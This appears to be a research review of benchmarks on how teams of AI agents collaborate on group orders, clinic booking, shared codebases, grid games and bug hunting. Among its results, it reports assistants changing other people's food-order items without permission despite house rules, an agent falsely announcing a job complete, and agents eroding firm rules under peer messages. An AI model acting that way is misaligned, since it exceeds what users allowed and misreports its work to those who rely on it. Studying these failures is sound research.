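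Both teams did worse with a leader who had no guidance and better with stated priorities. The results with stated priorities come from only four or five rollouts each, so the difference between Opus 5's 97% and 83% may mean little. Sonnet 5 seems to have needed to be told explicitly that one fix had to be dropped.

In the group orders, letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. Timing was the larger problem. Someone sent the special request to the assistant that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed rollouts, but that assistant saw it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. The system delivers a message when the recipient finishes its current turn, although assistants can look up earlier messages themselves.

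Paliskara and colleagues therefore reran failed rollouts with checkout blocked until the assistant had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without the block. The block thus added about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5.

The clinic agents improved most when they had an explicit procedure, which was to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering an alternative, act on facts they heard from other callers, and book before ending the call. Opus 5's team rose from 70.5% to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both teams did better than their coordinators, but the coordinators didn't have the procedure, so this doesn't show that a team is better than an equally well-instructed single agent.

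### Unwilling, mistaken or badly instructed?

Most remedies can work in more than one way, so fixing a failure does not establish its cause. A bonus for sharing gives a reluctant agent a reason to help, but a confused agent can also learn from it that sending information is good. Step-by-step instructions can likewise inform an agent or overcome its reluctance. A better test for o3 would be to state plainly that the sender keeps its copy, without offering a bonus. If o3 then completed about 100 tasks, misunderstanding would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 34, the case for unwillingness would be much stronger.

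In the code releases, missing information is a more likely cause of the ordering errors than selfishness. Every agent had a general instruction to let the least critical fix slip, but was given only its own user's reasons for urgency. Teams put pairs of fixes in the right order 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator, which had information from all four users.

Missing information explains fewer of the failures in the clinic, at least for Opus 5. When the facts were scattered and its team failed an urgent patient, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The explicit procedure fixed most of this, so the agents were probably unsure how far to go for an urgent patient. With Sonnet 5, an agent had every relevant fact in only 47% of the failed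 cases, so its agents more often lacked the facts as well.

The group orders are the best evidence that clear instructions aren't always enough. Paliskara and colleagues gave the assistants house rules against ordering too early and, for food orders, against changing another person's items without permission. Opus 5's teams then honoured the special request in 58% of rollouts, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5's in 61%, up from 37%. But overrides still occurred in 73% of Opus 5's rollouts and 58% of Sonnet 5's. More than 90% of the override edits to another person's items came before that person's assistant had sent any message.

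These agents had the rules and often didn't follow them, but this could be carelessness as much as unwillingness. In the token-budget setting, Opus 5 never cancelled or paused another user's job without consent, so it doesn't seem to disregard other users in general. Its behaviour depended on the setting, so one game isn't enough to label a model uncooperative.

Sometimes an agent is right not to help. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that schedule meetings on behalf of different people and have to decide how much to reveal about them. Before scoring such a test, researchers need to decide what each assistant ought to share. Otherwise, they may count protecting a user's privacy as a failure to cooperate.

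## From two-agent tests to larger teams and real work

On Sun and colleagues' 32 puzzles, two copies of GPT-5 score about 6% lower than one copy alone, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 score about 8% lower. The drop is far larger for both models when they write software together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same code. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks their reference solutions conflict. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, though the two can message each other at any time. A program then merges the copies and runs the tests for both features. For the solo score, one agent adds both features.

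| Model | Solo | Self-pair | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

When collaborating, GPT-5 and Claude lose roughly six times as large a share of their solo score here as on the puzzles. This supports Davidson and colleagues' conjecture that the collaboration gap is larger in real work, and means that a puzzle score can badly understate the loss.

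The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5 completes fewer than half of these tasks alone and the benchmark deliberately selects features that overlap. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues partly address this by looking at tasks where each agent could build its own feature separately. Pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, compared with three out of ten for the agents. The developers may also have been better programmers, but their results show that two people can divide this work successfully.

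### Agreeing on where but not on what

The agents in *CooperBench* spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, with almost no effect on success. Pairs of GPT-5 agents completed 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could communicate. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge and no further repair, the pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But this advantage disappeared when Khatua and colleagues also used automatic methods to resolve leftover conflicts, because the messages had mostly prevented problems that software could fix anyway.

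In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items in a list. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values, and it should have been off by default. One agent's message gave that default, but a later message from the other listed the option as on, and neither agent corrected the contradiction. They appeared to agree while meaning different things, like the copies of Grok-3 that read coordinates in opposite orders.

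### Two developers who don't know about each other

The *CooperBench* agents knew that they had a partner. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead study agents whose developers make separate requests about the same code without consulting each other. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks. In the 70 complementary tasks, the two changes have to work together, which they won't if, for example, one agent's function returns a list and the other agent's code expects a dictionary. In the 85 contradictory tasks, both agents need to rewrite the same code. Simply merging two correct solutions fails, but there is a version that satisfies both requests.

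These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks:

| How the agents work | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Aware of each other, no messages | 26% | 60% |
| With messages | 20% | 63% |
| With messages and instructions to reconcile each change | 22% | 71% |
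| With messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

The fall from 62% to 16% doesn't measure the agents' ability to collaborate, because they had no chance to. The results with messages are more informative. Even with the most successful message system, which gave each agent an inbox, the pairs reached only 32% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones.

Showing each agent the other's request raised success on contradictory tasks to 56%. Much of the loss therefore came from agents failing to find out what the other needed. But in 15% of the conversations in this condition, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, so those scores reflect one agent's programming skill more than teamwork.

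Timing was another problem. The agents usually sent messages before they began editing, but their partners left about a third of them unread and read only 21% to 23% before making their own first edit. The maze can't reveal this weakness because its agents take turns and receive every message before replying. The assistants in MAMUBench's group orders had the same problem. Delivering messages sooner isn't a complete remedy, though, since *CooperBench* put each message straight into the recipient's next prompt and its agents still had trouble working together.

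Letting one agent finish before the other started recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as working simultaneously. Mediratta and colleagues found the same pattern with three open models, each run in two coding tools. On average, the models solved 60% of contradictory tasks alone, 19% when working simultaneously without contact, and 60% when working one after the other. However, the second agent has to wait, which becomes impractical when hundreds of agents share a code base.

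### What changes with more agents

Adding agents to a shared task creates more ways for their work to clash. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each agent adds a feature that has to work. If the features failed independently, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual fall is steeper, which makes sense because each new agent can conflict with all the others. But without scores for a single agent building three or four features, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from having more to program.

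Physical tasks show similar clashes. Two copies of a model sometimes reached for the same object in the household jobs, and when a team had five copies of Qwen3-VL-32B, Liu and colleagues found duplicate grabs in 57.4% of jobs. In 1% to 1.5% of cases, one agent wrongly announced that the job was complete and the team stopped early. This did more damage than the duplicate grabs and sharply reduced success.

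Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each group had 10 to 80 copies of one Claude model, which shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed changes entered the main version and how much the agents worked on the same files.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of accepted changes fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that agents collaborated well. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial shared work.

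All the games were poor, whichever model built them. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Copies of one model can also interfere with each other by making the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their code branch.

A newer model, Mythos 5, did much better when the task was to pool facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. As in Li, Naito and Shirado's group decisions, the shared facts favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. The design resembles the split-information puzzles, and the result shows that at least one model keeps most of its solo performance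 in a group larger than two. Mythos 5 wasn't tested in the game-building experiment, so we don't know whether this skill carries over to shared programming.

### Losing a constraint along the way

In a pair, every message goes straight to the agent that needs it, but in a larger team, information may pass through several agents first. For example, if each agent passes on a fact 90% of the time, only 59% of facts get through five steps.

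*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests for such losses with 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and the running of computer systems. In one example, three agents prepare to deploy a program. The first specifies a verified software image, the second specifies a different one, and the third has to combine their instructions. The third agent produces a complete and valid deployment file that leaves out the verified image. A test that only checks whether the file is valid would miss the error.

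Each task plants a piece of information or an instruction and tracks what happens to it. The benchmark measures four risks:

| Risk | What the researchers plant | Measure | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule weakens | A firm rule, followed by messages from other agents that treat breaking it as normal | Share of the agent's turns that break the rule | 0.9–10.1% |
| A fact gets lost | A unique identifier that should pass through the team | How far it travels, as a share of the full distance | 62.6–94.0% |
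| A false belief spreads | A false statement given to one agent | Share of later responses that rely on it | 17.7–40.3% |
| Private information leaks | Identifiers from an earlier, private task | Share that appear in the next task | 2.6–4.9% |

Qwen3.5-35B was best at keeping rules and passing on identifiers, while GPT-4.1-mini was best at resisting false beliefs. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on all four measures, although the differences in leakage were too small to distinguish any two models reliably. These are small or older models, so the ranges are weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

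How the agents were connected affected how well facts were kept about as much as the choice of model did. With GPT-4.1-mini, identifiers travelled on average only half of the full distance in teams where several agents reported to one that combined their messages. Almost every identifier got through when all the agents could contact each other directly. Mazumder and colleagues also found that the combining teams lost identifiers 1.6 to 5 times as often per step as simple chains did, probably because an agent combining several reports drops details that appear in only one of them.

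Each task was written for one particular arrangement of agents, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. The researchers reduced this risk by balancing the tasks' subject and complexity. They didn't test whether a poor score on any of the four measures predicts failure at the overall job. Whether the job fails depends on whether the lost detail matters. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding weak points in a planned system than for estimating how often that system will fail.

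### When communicating agents beat independent ones

A team of agents may still be useful, for example when its members search for different things and needn't depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could search where they liked, discuss their work on a forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

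With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each told to search a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the group and three for the independent agents. However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents were told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The experiment had no independent agents that were free to choose where to search, so we can't tell how much the group gained from talking.

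Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *TeamGym*, make a closer comparison in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Their agents, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, played 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, each with six to ten levels, in which players have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar grid world. Agents in communicating teams had the same goal and no assigned roles, and they posted their findings to shared files. Independent agents each had the same number of moves but no contact with one another. Either kind of group counted as solving a game if any member solved it.

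Park and colleagues calculated the independent agents' score from 64 solo attempts at each game. If s of n attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts succeeds is

```
best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One game had 6 successes in 64 attempts, so a single agent solved it 9.4% of the time and three independent agents would solve it 25.9% of the time. Three communicating agents solved it in 90% of trials. The averages over all 25 games are much lower, because most were too hard for this model:

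| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Communicating | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

According to the paper's summary, k communicating agents match about 4k independent ones, but the advantage is 4.3-fold for three agents and 6.6-fold for five. The five-agent teams succeeded in only four games. One of these, which no agent solved in 64 solo attempts, contributed about a third of the teams' average. The advantage could therefore be very different for another set of games, although such large gains on individual games are unlikely to be due to chance.

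By the end, the communicating agents had written almost twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens don't explain their success, because the 13 and 33 independent agents that matched them wrote 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams. But communication didn't help at small budgets, where independent agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens. In two games, Park and colleagues made five communicating agents share the moves normally given to one, and the team did worse than a single agent.

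A simple model explains how teams can do so well. Suppose a task has several stages, and X is the time an agent needs to complete a stage. Then

```
independent time = min over agents (sum of X over stages)
team time        = sum over stages (min of X over agents)
```

Suppose Ana needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while Ben needs five for the first and one for the second. Working separately, each finishes after six hours. If they share each breakthrough, Ana solves the first stage in one hour and Ben then solves the second in another, so they finish in two. This assumes that sharing takes no time and that both agents recognise a real breakthrough. With only one stage, the two formulas give the same answer.

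The model also fits some longer projects with clear scores. On a problem of packing irregular shapes into a rectangle, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents, given the same total working time, scored 0.883. In the best team, one agent proposed a better rule for placing pieces, a second made it fast enough to use, and a third improved the rule.

### When a single agent does as well

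Other studies find much less benefit. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared 260 combinations of team structure, model and benchmark while holding computing budgets constant. A single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. Above a certain score, adding agents was unlikely to help, and this rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 94% of further tests on two benchmarks. *TeamBench* (2026) also found that teams helped when single agents struggled and hurt when single agents did well.

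*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven single-agent and team set-ups on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1, an older model, and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. *PACE* has the largest collection of results, pooled from 516 team configurations in nine studies. The teams beat the single-agent baseline in 35% of comparisons and scored 2.6 percentage points below it on average.

These results conflict less with those of Park and colleagues than they first appear to. A single copy of Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer than 1% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a team had plenty of room to do better. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the benchmark easily, so a team of them would have little to gain.

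The measured benefit of a team also depends on the baseline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Park and colleagues found that one agent succeeded 52.5% of the time and two communicating agents 60.7%, but at least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. In a study by Choi and colleagues in the *PACE* collection, teams scored 4.5 points above a single attempt but 3.1 points below a majority vote among independent attempts. A fair test of communication has to give the independent agents as many attempts, or as much computation, as the team.

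Terminal-Bench also differs from the grid games in its feedback. Agents in the games know when they have completed a level, so they can safely build on a teammate's progress. In many of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, agents can check only some of the requirements before final grading. Park and colleagues suggest that this is why sharing progress didn't help on Terminal-Bench, though they tested too few runs to be sure.

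The hardest disagreement to resolve concerns tasks whose steps depend on each other. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that teams were more likely than single agents to get stuck on such tasks, with team members waiting on one another, and concludes that teams help only when the work divides well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, even gives a cut-off, at about 0.40 on its scale of task complexity. But two very different tasks score almost the same on that scale: a set of financial tasks that the paper describes as moderately easy to divide (0.407) and a crafting game that it describes as highly sequential (0.419). The scale therefore seems to miss how well a task divides, which is the property that matters most.

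The grid games are strictly sequential too, yet teams did well in them. The difference may be what each agent depends on. In ParallACT, each agent's half must fit another half that is still changing. In Park and colleagues' experiments, every agent can attempt the whole task, and agents build on results that already work. This would also explain why the ParallACT agents did so well when one waited for the other to finish.

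### A team's gain and its members' ability

A large team gain doesn't show that the members collaborate well. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time. At least one of five independent copies will solve it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), with no messages exchanged. Now suppose another model solves a task 95% of the time when it works alone with all the information, and two copies also solve it 95% of the time when the information is split between them. The pair loses nothing by having to collaborate, but it does no better than the single agent.

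Comparing a communicating team with the same number of independent agents controls for the benefit of extra attempts, but the result still depends on how the researchers organise the team. Park and colleagues told their agents to try different approaches, publish evidence and adopt a teammate's method only if it was clearly better. A model might seem to collaborate well with these instructions but poorly without them. Each agent also had the whole problem, so it could succeed while ignoring its partners.

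A developer deciding whether to use a team needs to compare it with the best alternative at the same cost, whether that is a single agent or several working independently. If separate companies or access rules already make a team necessary, that comparison doesn't help the developer choose models for it. For that, the developer needs each candidate's team and solo scores on the same work.
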